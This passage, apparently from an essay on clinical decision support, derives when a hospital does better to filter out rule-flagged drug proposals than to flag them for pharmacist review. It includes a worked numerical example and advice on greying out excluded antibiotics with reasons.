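The results of that sample can help the hospital choose separately for each rule. Let *w* be the share of a rule's removals that are wrong. As before, pharmacists approve a share *a* of flagged harmful proposals, at a cost of *v* each, and the flag makes them reject a share *r* of sound ones, at a cost of *u* each. Leaving aside reading time and any change in how carefully pharmacists read the other proposals, filtering is better than flagging when

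(1 − *w*)·*a·v* > *w*(1 − *r*)·*u*.

Suppose pharmacists approve 10% of flagged harmful proposals (*a*) and reject 40% of flagged sound ones (*r*), and approving a harmful proposal is nine times as bad as losing a sound one. The hospital should then filter if fewer than 60% of the proposals the rule removes are sound. If *a* is only 2%, that limit drops to about 23%. A hospital that hasn't measured *a* and *r* should start with flags, because it can measure them only while pharmacists see the flagged proposals.

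Filtering a menu of treatment options needs more caution than filtering a queue of recommendations for review. If a hospital has tested its shortlist and found that it contains the right drug in a high share of cases, showing only the shortlisted drugs may well improve decisions. Otherwise, it should show excluded antibiotics in grey, with the reason for each exclusion and a way to contest it.
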